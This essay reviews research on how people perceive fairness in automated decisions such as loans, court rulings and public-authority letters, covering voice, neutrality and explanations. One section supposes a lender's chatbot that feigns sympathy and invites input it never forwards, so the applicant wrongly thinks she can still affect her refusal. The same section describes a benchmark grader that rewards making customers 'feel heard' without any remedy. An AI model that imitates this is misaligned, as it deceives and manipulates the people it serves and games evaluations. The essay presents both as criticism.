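An explanation can leave a person well informed but still unheard, unless it also helps them make their case or responds to what they said. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* describes an experiment in which 267 people judged automated loan decisions. Explanations made participants think they had been fairly informed, while the chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure was fairer. Both judgments contributed to their overall view of fairness.

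### What voice requires of an explanation

The applicant needs *advance notice of what counts* to put her case well. If she doesn't know that the lender looks only at income and recorded debt, she may send a reference from her employer but not the receipt. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on how government agencies use AI, observes that people who are denied benefits often do not know what evidence would support their case. Similarly, some people in Lee and colleagues' experiment put all their points on one or two items and others spread them widely, without knowing how this would affect their share.

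Advance notice explains the rule before the decision is made. Most explanations of automated decisions come with the refusal, which is too late to serve as notice. The notice should cover the inputs, whether each one raises or lowers the score, and the evidence the lender will accept. Chatbots could help provide this information. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) examined chatbot help for people applying for American food benefits. Participants imagined asking which document to submit, and they liked being told why the system considered each element of their case.

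The explanation must also give her *an opening to add facts*. This means telling her what the lender believes about her in particular, where each figure came from and how to correct it. "High debt" is no use to someone trying to find an error. "€15,000 owed, according to a record from last January" lets her see at once that the figure is out of date. The opening must lead to a person or process that can change the record and compute the score again. (Formal rights of appeal are a separate matter, since they apply after the decision.)

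Finally, she needs *an answer that shows how the lender weighed her points*. For the receipt, the lender could write that it has checked the payment, lowered its figure for her debt to €10,000 and approved the loan. For her mother's illness, a truthful answer might be that the lender read what she wrote but doesn't consider why people borrow, because it has found that their reasons don't help predict repayment. She may dislike this answer, but it addresses what she said and gives her a reason that she can accept or dispute.

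This answer needs to be faithful to how the decision was made. A letter stating that the lender "carefully considered your circumstances" is false if the decision came only from a formula with no input for them. With the loan model, anyone can check whether her statement affected the score by computing it with and without the statement. This is harder with a large model that takes free text as input, because deleting a sentence may change the score for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

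Notice and a chance to add facts also make decisions more accurate, so someone who cares only about correctness would want them too. But an answer to a point that could never have affected the score does not help verify the decision, so an auditor could skip it. If the applicant still wants that answer after the lender has corrected its record of her debt, she is asking to have her view considered.

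### A polite chatbot and a fixed score

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot. It asks the applicant about her situation, says how hard it must have been to care for her mother, summarises what she has told it and thanks her for the receipt. The lender computed her score an hour before this conversation, which it never reads, and she receives the refusal the next day.

The chatbot may have told her truthfully which factors count, so it could satisfy the requirement of notice. She cannot use it to add facts, because the receipt is not sent to anyone. It also cannot tell her how the lender weighed her points, because the lender did not weigh them. Nobody has considered her view. A language model produced sympathetic sentences about it, but the model had no power over the loan and passed nothing on to anyone who did.

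She might still think the process was fairer. *Let the user have a say* suggests that people give a system credit for asking, and *Action or opportunity* suggests that the invitation alone can be enough. Such a chatbot would then raise the lender's perceived legitimacy, but not its normative legitimacy or the accuracy of its decisions. It would also be worse than the late voice in Lind and colleagues' experiment, because those students knew the goal was already set, whereas the applicant thinks she can still affect the decision.

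The usual ways of evaluating such chatbots could miss the problem. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used simulated conversations to test how well AI agents handle customer complaints. An agent earns credit under its grading instructions for follow-up questions that help the customer "feel heard", and can score well without offering any material remedy. The agent should also explain what is known, what remains uncertain and what can realistically happen, and offer a credible route to a review if it cannot settle the complaint. These are good safeguards, but the grader sees only the finished conversation and so cannot tell whether anybody carries out a promised review.

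A better test would look at what happens after the conversation. Among applicants who gave the chatbot a valid correction, an auditor could count how many had their records changed and how many had their scores recalculated. If both counts are zero, the chatbot gives applicants no voice in the strict sense, however polite it is. An applicant cannot run this test herself, but she may hear from others who sent receipts and got the same letter. Folger's experiments suggest that she would then be angrier than if the lender had never asked for her input.

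The lender could avoid this by connecting the chatbot to the record, so that a verified receipt changes the debt figure before the score becomes final. Otherwise, it could at least have the chatbot tell her that the decision is already made and what, if anything, will happen to her comments. The 1990 experiment gives some reason to think that people value commenting even after a decision is made, provided someone reads what they write.

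## Whether everyone was judged by the same rules

The lender could read the loan applicant's receipt, correct her record and still refuse her under a rule that it waives for other people. She would have had her say, but she could object that the lender was not neutral, because it did not apply the same rules to everyone.

A lender can fail one part of neutrality (consistent rules, relevant facts or no bias) while meeting the other two. The lender is inconsistent if it refuses her with a score of 1.5 but approves somebody else with the same score. It uses an irrelevant fact if it deducts points for a winter birthday, even if it does so for everyone. It is biased if it chose the cut-off to keep out people it dislikes, even if it applies that cut-off to everyone and looks only at relevant facts.

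Neutrality also differs from accuracy, which Leventhal listed as a separate rule of fairness. A formula that added debt to the score instead of subtracting it would be consistent but often wrong. A lottery would be consistent and unbiased but would ignore every relevant fact, though one person Binns and colleagues interviewed thought "the fair thing would be to just do it completely randomly". A system can also be right most of the time but make most of its mistakes about one group.

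Suppose the lender is right to refuse the applicant but approves her neighbour on identical figures. She can complain that the lender was not neutral, but not that its decision about her was inaccurate. If she cared only about accuracy, the neighbour's loan would matter to her only as evidence that the lender makes mistakes.

### Forty mistaken refusals

The table shows an invented lender's decisions about two groups of 200 applicants. In each group, half the applicants would repay a loan.

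| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 10 | 30 |
| Applicants who would default | 100 | 100 |
| Would-be defaulters refused | 90 | 90 |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 10% | 25% |

The lender gets 340 of its 400 decisions right, an accuracy of 85%. It would be just as accurate if it wrongly refused 20 people in each group, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether wrongful refusals are spread evenly across the groups.

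Suppose the lender applies the loan formula to everyone, but people in group B more often borrow from small firms that are slow to report repayments. The lender's records then overstate their debts more often. Each of the 40 people it wrongly refuses gets a letter with her income, her recorded debt, her score and the cut-off. Every letter is faithful, because those figures did produce the refusal. The lender could also truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had €5,000 less debt.

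Such a letter may even help its reader find the mistake in her own case, since she can compare the debt figure with her receipts. But she can't learn from it that the lender makes this mistake three times as often in her group. More detail about her own application wouldn't help, because the difference only appears when somebody compares many applications.

Comparing letters with friends wouldn't help much either. Among ten creditworthy people from each group, we would expect one mistaken refusal in group A and three in group B, and chance often produces a gap like that. With 100 people from each group, we would expect 10 and 30 mistaken refusals. If the lender made mistakes equally often with both groups, a gap of 20 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

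Someone who cares only about accuracy can also use the group figures. A refusal is wrong one time in four in group B and one time in ten in group A, so a refused member of group B has more reason to check whether her refusal was wrong. Wanting to know how a system treats different groups therefore doesn't prove that someone cares about legitimacy.

### What would reveal the difference

The simplest check is to find two people with the same recorded income and debt and see whether they got the same decision. An investigator could also send in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group. Both checks test whether the lender applies the same rules to everyone. The lender in the example does, so neither check would reveal a problem.

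*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a way to make this kind of comparison, using feature attributions to measure whether a model decides about different groups in the same way. In tests on one synthetic and eight real datasets, the method identified the inputs responsible for unfair treatment, and correcting the problem reduced performance only slightly. So explanations can help establish neutrality if somebody gathers enough of them. But this method could also miss the slow reporting, since two people with the same recorded figures get the same attributions regardless of their group.

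Comparing error rates between the groups would reveal the difference. An auditor would find that the lender refused 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 30% in the other. These rates are hard to calculate because a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a random sample of them anyway or check how they repaid other lenders. The lender also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to.

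But equal error rates wouldn't prove that the lender is fair. Zhang (2022) argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that most prominent statistical definitions of fairness equalise some form of accuracy between groups, and that this is difficult to measure and not enough for equal justice. The lender could equalise its rates without helping anyone, by wrongly refusing another 20 people in group A.

Error rates don't identify the cause of a gap either. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, treat these rates as a measure of fair outcomes, not of a fair process. To trace the gap to slow reporting, an auditor would need the lender's records and outside evidence of what people actually owed. The auditor should also be independent, because a lender that audits itself can choose which comparisons to publish. A refusal letter could then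 give the results and name the auditor, but the applicant would have to take the results on trust.

### How neutral machines seem

Few people see an audit, so most have to go by their impressions. A formula has no personal ties that could lead to favouritism, and it can seem fairer because it is unemotional, as in Choi and Chao's experiments. Other research is divided. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) cites a survey in which students thought university admissions by an algorithm were fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee, but also several studies in which people preferred a human judge.

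Their own experiment varied how much a computer contributed to public decisions. They recruited 1,598 Americans online, and each read about decisions on where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Depending on their group, participants read that a human, a computer, or a human with a computer's help made the decisions. In some of the versions with help, the person always included their own analysis, while in others the person usually relied on the computer's. Participants did not learn how any case turned out. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

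| Who decides | Fairness, all three settings | Fairness, policing only | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human who always analyses the case too | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.90 |
| Human who usually follows the computer | 4.84 | 4.74 | 5.01 |
| Computer alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.83 |

Participants thought the computer alone was the least fair, although they did not expect it to be significantly less accurate than the human alone. Adjusting for expected accuracy left the computer's disadvantage in fairness about the same, but removed much of the advantage of combining a computer with a careful human. People seem to like the combination largely because they expect it to be more accurate, and to dislike full automation for some other reason.

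That reason might be a concern for legitimacy, but we can't tell which one from the experiment, because the researchers asked about fairness in general and not about bias or consistency. The disadvantage was also small, at a quarter of a point, and every procedure scored above the middle of the scale.

In policing, the human's advantage over the computer disappeared. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people may have lost trust in officers after repeated abuses. They cite an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black members. So people may value a machine's neutrality most when they doubt that the person it would replace is neutral.

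### Reduced to a percentage

Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in Britain about automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Some accepted judgments based on statistics, such as higher insurance prices for young men, who have more accidents. Others objected to judging people by statistics at all. One called it "simply reducing a human being to a percentage", and another pointed out that the person in the scenario was not the same as the people in the data.

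The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactual explanations, a similar past case, and statistics about people with the same characteristics. In one online experiment, 325 people saw either one kind throughout or no explanation. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In another, 65 people saw all four kinds for the same applicant, and the decision tended to seem least fair when explained by a similar past case, especially compared with the counterfactual. Since real applicants usually get only one explanation, the first result is probably the better guide to how they would react.

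The low ratings for past cases are weak evidence that people don't want comparisons with others, because these were poor comparisons for judging neutrality. In the insurance scenario, the explanation described Claire, an earlier customer with a similar driving record who later had an accident. Her accident supported the prediction, but participants didn't learn what the company had charged her, so they couldn't tell whether it treated similar customers alike. The statistics had a similar gap. They included the share of female drivers who qualified for the cheapest price (29%), but no figure for men and no error rates.

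Managers at Google proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. They could show that the algorithms were as accurate as people and more efficient, but the company's engineers still rejected the plan. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) describe this case in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*. They think the engineers objected because people expect an algorithm to turn personal qualities into numbers and so lose the context that gives those qualities meaning.

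In the first of five studies, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. They rated the fairness of the decisions at 4.92 out of 7 when managers made them and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They believed the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

The difference was much smaller among 1,654 university employees who read about a possible new system for deciding promotions, pay and layoffs. They rated a human team at 3.52 and an algorithm at 3.35. The criteria mattered slightly more than who applied them. Systems that focused on leadership, attitude and potential scored 3.58, while those that focused on hours, profitability and completed projects scored 3.30.

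In the last of Newman and colleagues' studies, 213 students prepared for recorded interviews that they thought could lead to real jobs. Some learned in detail what the evaluator would look for, such as past achievements and tone of voice. The extra detail made the process seem fairer when the evaluator was human, but not when it was an algorithm. The researchers conclude that people doubt that an algorithm can use the right information, even when it has that information.

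Newman and colleagues interpret the complaint about being reduced to a number as mainly about accuracy rather than dignity, because people think the decision rests on incomplete information. This seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that expected accuracy did not explain the dislike of full automation, but both could be right. Someone may believe that a computer predicts well and still think it left out things about her that deserved attention. Newman and colleagues also accept that an employee may feel disrespected if her employer refuses her a promotion without considering all the relevant facts.

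### Which facts people think it fair to use

Binns and colleagues suspect that the kind of explanation mattered so little because people already had strong views about the facts behind the decision. The computer scientist Nina Grgić-Hlača and her co-workers studied such views directly.

In *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues score a model by the share of people who think all its inputs are fair to use. Suppose a loan formula uses income and debt. If 90 out of 100 people approve of using income and 80 approve of using debt, between 70 and 80 approve of both, and the formula scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Adding an input can never raise this score, because it can only give people something else to object to. But extra inputs often improve predictions. Using data on American defendants and New York police stops, the researchers found that making the process fair in people's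 eyes always reduced accuracy.

People do take accuracy into account, though. For each input, the researchers asked 200 online workers whether it was fair to use, and whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate. Approval was higher in the second case. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who approved of an input at first but rejected it once it improved accuracy, which biased the result upward. They excluded fewer than 5% of participants for this and one other reason combined, so the exclusions probably made little difference.

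Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans to judge the fairness of using ten kinds of information that feed into COMPAS, a commercial program that helps judges decide on bail (*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*). Of the 196 recruited through an online work platform, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% thought it fair to use the defendant's criminal record. Only 26% thought it fair to use the criminal records of family and friends, and 21% thought it fair to use education and behaviour at school.

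In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers about why an input was fair or unfair. Reliability and whether the input makes a breach of bail more likely were each cited in over 40%. All of these concern accuracy at least in part. But people's judgments also depended on whether the information was private and whether the defendant had any choice about it, and an input that is private and outside the defendant's control can still predict well.

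Participants disagreed most about whether an input would disadvantage a protected group. We would expect this from the two-group example, because nobody can tell from the words "recorded debt" that the records are worse for group B.

Opinions on inputs also vary with politics and experience. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) asked 329 Americans how fair it was to use eight inputs in bail decisions. Very conservative people rated the inputs about a point fairer on a 7-point scale than very liberal people, but both groups ranked them in much the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offences 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. This is a reason to consult people with such experience before choosing the inputs, although the survey can't show that attending a hearing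 changed their minds.

### The same rule or a closer look

Applying the same rules to everyone can conflict with paying attention to the individual. The formula gives the applicant, who borrowed while caring for her mother, the same score as someone with the same income who ran up the same debt by gambling. The lender sees this as consistent, but the applicant may feel that it overlooks an important difference.

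The best argument for holding to the rule is that exceptions let bias in. Suppose the lender in the two-group example lets people ask an officer to reconsider. Eight of the ten people wrongly refused in group A know how to ask and succeed, but only six of the thirty in group B do. Mistaken refusals fall from 40 to 26, so the lender becomes more accurate. But 24 of the remaining mistakes are in group B and only 2 are in group A, so the ratio between the groups rises from 3:1 to 12:1. Real decision-makers can also widen such gaps in other ways. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research in which people given an algorithm's advice on bail were more likely to depart from it in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped white ones.

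However, treating like cases alike is fair only if the rule groups cases correctly. A lender that ignores why people borrow assumes the reason doesn't matter, and it may be wrong. The lender can reply that carers and gamblers with the same debts default equally often. That is a good answer if only repayment matters, but many people in the COMPAS survey also cared about whether somebody had a choice. Also, no list of inputs can cover everything that might happen to a person.

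Much of the conflict disappears if the lender turns good exceptions into rules. If one applicant's debt should count for less because the applicant was caring for a sick parent, the same should apply to everyone, and the lender can add it to the formula. The lender would then have to check such claims, and the formula would become longer and harder to explain. For circumstances that nobody foresaw, an officer could depart from the formula, write down why and make the same exception for the next person in that position. An auditor could then compare how often each group gets an exception.

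A token human role probably won't satisfy people. In another of the studies by Newman and colleagues, 189 people judged different ways of setting staff bonuses. Letting a human team adjust an algorithm's figures by up to 10% did little to make the process seem fair. Participants thought it fairer when the team made the decision and could consult the algorithm. Together with the high ratings for a human who always analyses the case, this suggests that people want somebody to examine each application properly. Doing that would give up much of the saving expected from automation.

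An easier step would be for the lender to publish its exceptions. If the refusal letter listed the circumstances in which the lender has departed from its formula, the applicant could see whether it had ever made allowances for a carer and, if so, ask for the same treatment.

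## What giving reasons does for the person refused

Suppose the lender checks its records again and finds that the loan applicant really does owe €15,000. The formula gives her 1.5, as it would anyone with her figures, and the refusal stands. The lender can write only that it is unable to offer her a loan, or it can also tell her why. (Whether it owes her a reason is a moral question.) The reason won't change this decision, but in most experiments people took a refusal better when they were given a reason.

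Someone refused a loan might welcome a reason because she can check it, or because it shows that the lender thought she deserved to hear it. The experiments provide stronger evidence that reasons help than they do about which of these explains why.

### Excuses, justifications and apologies

Employees seldom see how their managers reach decisions, so a manager's explanation may be all they have to judge by. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of research on such explanations. In an early study, Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro gave business students descriptions of managers who had behaved questionably. Half the students also read an excuse for the behaviour, and they thought the manager was fairer than the other half did.

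Bies and Shapiro then asked students to recall a time when their own boss had turned down a request. Students who thought the boss had explained the refusal adequately reported less anger and resentment. This second result is only a correlation, and people who like their boss are probably easier to satisfy.

Bies also sorted explanations into kinds. The table applies them to the loan.

| Kind of explanation | How it works | What the lender could write |
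|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Admits that the result is bad but denies responsibility | "Banking rules don't let us lend to anyone with your level of debt." |
| Appeal to higher goals | Accepts responsibility but presents the decision as serving a good purpose | "We turn people down when a loan would probably leave them worse off." |
| Favourable comparison | Accepts responsibility but offers a standard that makes the result look better | "Other lenders would make you wait two years, but you can reapply in six months." |
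| Apology | Accepts responsibility and does not play down the harm | "We should have told you our limits before you applied, and we are sorry." |

Researchers in this field call the middle two "justifications". In *To justify or excuse?*, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) pooled 54 independent samples and compared excuses with justifications. Both strongly affected how fair people thought things were and whether they then cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The effects were larger after bad outcomes, and excuses worked better than justifications.

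Shaw and colleagues based their predictions on *fairness theory*, the idea that people judge a bad result by comparing it with what might have happened instead. A good excuse makes it hard to imagine the decision-maker acting differently. When decision-makers give a justification, they admit they had a choice and defend the one they made, which leaves more to dispute.

A lender that uses a formula can always give the excuse that "the system" turned an applicant down. She might take this better than an admission that the lender picked the cut-off, but it would be misleading, because the lender did pick it. She might also respect the lender less. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which people imagined that their manager had refused a request. They found him friendlier when he put the responsibility on others, but thought he was a weaker leader.

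Bies and his colleagues found that explanations helped only when people thought them adequate and sincere. In experiments by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg, thorough information and signs of concern each made an explanation more effective, and the two together worked best. *Explanations*, a study of how companies recover from bad service, found that excuses and apologies satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when the explanation was good.

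A bad explanation can be worse than none. In one experiment, observers judged a diversity policy less fair when it came with an inadequate excuse than when it came with no explanation. In another, Black respondents read about the mistreatment of a Black person, and an excuse did not reduce their sense of injustice. The researchers suggest that these respondents identified with the victim and had experienced injustice themselves. A lender with a record of discrimination may not be able to repair its reputation with better refusal letters.

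Many researchers now treat explanations as a separate part of fairness called *informational justice*, which Colquitt (2006) describes as giving honest and adequate explanations for decisions. Others count explanations as part of procedural justice or of how politely an authority treats people. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, reviewed 183 studies and found that the different kinds of justice overlap considerably, though each adds something to people's overall view of fairness. Because of this overlap, someone who gets a good explanation may also rate the decision and how she was treated more highly, even if she learned nothing new about either.

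### What produced the refusal and what justifies it

Bies calls an excuse a "causal account", which is easy to confuse with a causal explanation. A letter with the applicant's score and the cut-off gives a causal explanation but no excuse, because the lender doesn't deny choosing the cut-off. The letter doesn't justify the cut-off either.

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that most techniques for explaining AI stop at this point. People affected by a decision also want to know why it is right, because they see the system as carrying out the intentions of whoever uses it.

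Kolářová and Schmude use "justification" to mean an account of the norms and values that guide the use of a system. They exclude text that merely rationalises a particular output. This restriction matters because a language model could easily write the applicant a persuasive defence of her refusal, and an equally persuasive defence of an approval. The letter would count as a justification in their sense only if it described aims that the lender really had when it adopted the formula.

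They also distinguish justifying one decision from justifying the whole system. To justify refusing the applicant, the lender might write that 30 in 100 past borrowers with scores like hers failed to repay, and that it lends only when it expects fewer than 10 in 100 to fail. To justify the system, it might explain that it considers only income and debt because it can verify both, and that it accepts some wrongful refusals in return for lower interest rates. The first explanation is also evidence about accuracy, so an applicant who cared only about correctness would want it too. The second would do little to help her find an error, but she would learn from it what the lender has decided to sacrifice and for whose benefit.

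Kolářová and Schmude think that a justification should set out values, include more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the two sides. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until a court stopped it in 2020. They drafted one sheet with arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people, and another listing the agency's stated ethical principles for the system. They suggest a further sheet could describe whether the system met these principles. That sheet seems essential, because without it a jobseeker can't tell whether the system follows the principles or the agency is only using them to promote it.

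Their paper argues for a position without testing it. They expect justifications to make a refusal easier to accept if the person shares the institution's aims, which seems plausible. An applicant who thinks lenders should take more risks on people who borrow to care for their parents may be no happier after reading the lender's reasons, but she will at least know what she disagrees with. Their view is also in some tension with the finding by Shaw and colleagues that excuses work better than justifications. A lender that only wants to calm people down may do best to blame something outside its control.

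### An explained court ruling

Most experiments with AI have tested causal explanations. In one of the most recent, Marius Claudy and other researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the main results.

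Explanations raised *cognitive trust*, which is confidence that the process is reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a 7-point scale. *Affective trust*, or emotional confidence in the process, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. (Fewer appeals are not necessarily good, since some rulings are wrong.)

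These are large changes, but even with explanations, affective trust stayed below the middle of the scale and people still leaned towards appealing.

The researchers also looked at why explanations increased trust. Participants who got an explanation felt that the court had treated them with more respect, and this feeling statistically accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This supports the relational account, in which people read an authority's behaviour as a sign of their own standing. But, as in Posch's police study, the researchers could randomise what people experienced but not how they felt about it, so some people may have felt respected because they already trusted the court.

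If we accept the figure, the result for cognitive trust is rather worrying. Knowing how an AI works, or how it reached a recommendation, doesn't tell anyone how often it is right. Yet people became more confident that the process was reliable, apparently in large part because they felt respected. Fairness heuristic theory predicts something like this, since people who can't check an outcome rely on how the authority treats them. A court could therefore gain a reputation for accuracy by treating people respectfully, without becoming more accurate.

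### Five letters from a public authority

Henning and Langenbach (2024) compared several kinds of reasons given by humans and machines in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population on age, gender and education. Each participant read about three requests to public authorities: an asylum seeker wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a graduate wanted to start a master's degree in psychology. The authority's answer either carried an official's signature or stated that a computer had made the decision automatically.

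The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare example, one group read only that the authority could not offer the mother a place. A second group also read that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". A third learned the rule, which was to allocate places according to the capacity of the chosen centres, so that children get care close to home when they need it. The last two groups also learned how the rule applied to her. One read that the centres she had picked were full, and the other read that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

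Participants rated how fair the decision and the treatment were on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added across the three cases, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason given | Decision by an official | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
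| The rule and what produced the result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Every kind of reason helped, and reasons about the particular case helped most. Throughout, people thought officials were fairer than computers, but the difference shrank from about half a point or more to about a fifth of a point when the letter discussed the individual case. In the asylum and university examples, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

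An applicant can use a case-specific reason to check the decision, for instance by asking the daycare centres whether they are full. The reason also suggests that the authority considered her case and not just its category. A desire for accuracy and a desire for procedural legitimacy would therefore both predict the result. The fairness ratings don't separate these motives either, because ratings of the decision and of the treatment were strongly correlated (0.88).

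### Rejections, loans and visas

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, also found that giving reasons helped AI decision-makers more than human ones. They asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, being asked interview questions that felt too personal, and then being rejected. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot conducted the interview and chose who went through to the next round. Half the participants got no explanation, and the other half read that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of experience in the field, as well as experience in senior management and the industry.

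On a 5-point scale, the explanation raised the perceived fairness of the AI's process from 1.70 to 2.10, and that of the human's from 2.12 to 2.32. It raised ratings of how respectfully the company had treated the applicant from 1.69 to 2.21 for the AI, and from 2.06 to 2.26 for the human. So an AI that gave reasons was rated about as well as a human who didn't. Explanations improved ratings of respectful treatment and outcome fairness more for the AI than for the human, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

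All of these scores are low, so the explanation only made negative reactions somewhat milder. The improvement in ratings of the process is also odd, because the successful candidates' experience has nothing to do with whether the interview was too personal. People may have given the company credit for giving any explanation.

*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* found that explanations made people feel informed and that the right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Participants in the experiment read that a bank had refused Kim a loan for either a house or a holiday. Everyone saw the ten things the bank had asked about, such as income and credit score. Half also learned how much weight each one had and what would have got Kim the loan.

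The explanation made the process seem more consistent but otherwise did little to improve people's view of the procedure. In *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making*, views of the procedure counted for about three times as much towards perceived overall fairness as views of the information (0.87 against 0.27). A bank that adds explanations but no way to contest its decisions may be improving the part that matters less to perceived fairness.

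Having a bank employee review uncertain cases made no detectable difference to how fair the procedure seemed. People thought Kim had little say, even with the right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without this right, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if Kim could ask for a new decision by a human.

Of the 134 people who saw the explanation, 23 mentioned that extra detail could make it harder to understand. Still, explanations seemed most helpful to people who knew little about AI, perhaps because the others could already guess how such a system works.

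An authority could let people inspect the algorithm instead of explaining a decision. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two approaches using a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations had more effect on trust than access to the algorithm did. They also increased trust in the human official to some extent, though the effects differed between the two cases.

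Most people can't read code, so they can reasonably value an explanation over access to the algorithm, even though an expert checking for errors would find the algorithm more useful. Their preference doesn't necessarily mean that they care little about accuracy. The experiment suggests that an authority can't expect much gratitude for publishing its software.

### Why the results differ

Explanations do not improve reactions to automated decisions in every experiment. In a 2021 study by Schlicker and colleagues, healthcare workers imagined that either a human or an automated scheduler had turned down their request for time off. Leaving out the explanation lowered perceived informational justice only when a human had made the decision.

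Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Some ask people about informational justice, meaning whether somebody explained the decision thoroughly and understandably. We would expect almost any decent explanation to improve those ratings. Explanations often have smaller effects on whether people think the procedure or the decision was fair. Binns and colleagues found that the kind of explanation made little difference to perceived fairness when each person saw only one kind.

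Expectations probably matter too. The healthcare workers may have felt slighted when a human gave no reason, but expected nothing better from a machine. Henning and Langenbach's participants started with a lower opinion of computers, so that opinion had more room to improve. Schlicker and colleagues' explanations also relied on general principles of fair distribution, whereas the most effective letters in the German study gave facts about the person's own case. If this is the important difference, the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

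The content of the reason also matters. In the daycare example, learning that the centres were full added 1.46 points, while learning that the mother could have looked further afield added only 1.06. The first reason is close to an excuse in Bies's sense, because the authority has no places to give. The second implies that she is partly to blame. In the other two examples, these two kinds of reason had about the same effect.

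Counterfactual explanations may make people resent a refusal more. According to fairness theory, people resent a bad result more when they can easily imagine a better one, and a counterfactual explanation describes a better one in detail. An applicant who learns that €5,000 less debt would have got her the loan gets useful advice, but also a vivid picture of what she missed. However, one example is weak evidence for this, and Henning and Langenbach found no significant difference overall between the two kinds of reason.

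Finally, almost all participants in these AI experiments were reacting to an imagined refusal, and in several experiments the person refused was someone else. No real system made the decisions, so the researchers could write whatever explanation they liked. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a plausible explanation, whether or not it accurately describes how a decision was made. A lender whose formula ignores employment history could improve its ratings just as much by sending applicants a convincing letter about their employment history.

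### Reasons with nothing in them

If a reason only has to be plausible, its content may hardly matter, at least for small requests. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, people agreed about as often when she added "because I have to make copies" as when she gave a real reason, and more often than when she gave none. When she had many pages, the empty reason, which Langer called "placebic", worked no better than none.

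Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with an app that recommended food. People who got empty explanations trusted the app about as much as people who got real ones. But only 30 people took part, split into three groups, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

Henning and Langenbach included a much larger test of this, a letter that mentioned only "the applicable regulations". When an official made the decision, that phrase raised perceived fairness by 0.39 points, nearly half as much as the best explanation did (0.82). When a computer made the decision, the phrase raised it by 0.30 points, about a quarter as much as the best explanation did (1.22). For the university application decided by an official, a reason about the student's own case did no better than the phrase.

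Nobody can check a decision using the words "applicable regulations", so whatever those words add can't come from helping people find errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that giving reasons does more than help people verify a result. Unlike asking to make copies because one has to make copies, though, citing regulations implies that the authority followed rules and didn't act on a whim, so readers may have taken the phrase as a sign of neutrality, or even of accuracy.

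The larger effect of case-specific reasons shows that content matters, especially when a computer makes the decision. People may assume that an official who mentions the regulations has read the file, but want evidence of this from a machine.

Other research suggests that empty reasons can backfire. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which people got a bad result with a polite message or an apology that had no real content. They thought this was less fair than getting no message at all, and suspected that somebody was trying to manipulate them. A dry reference to regulations may avoid that suspicion because it isn't ingratiating. The sympathetic chatbot that thanks the applicant for a receipt it never forwards would be more likely to arouse it.

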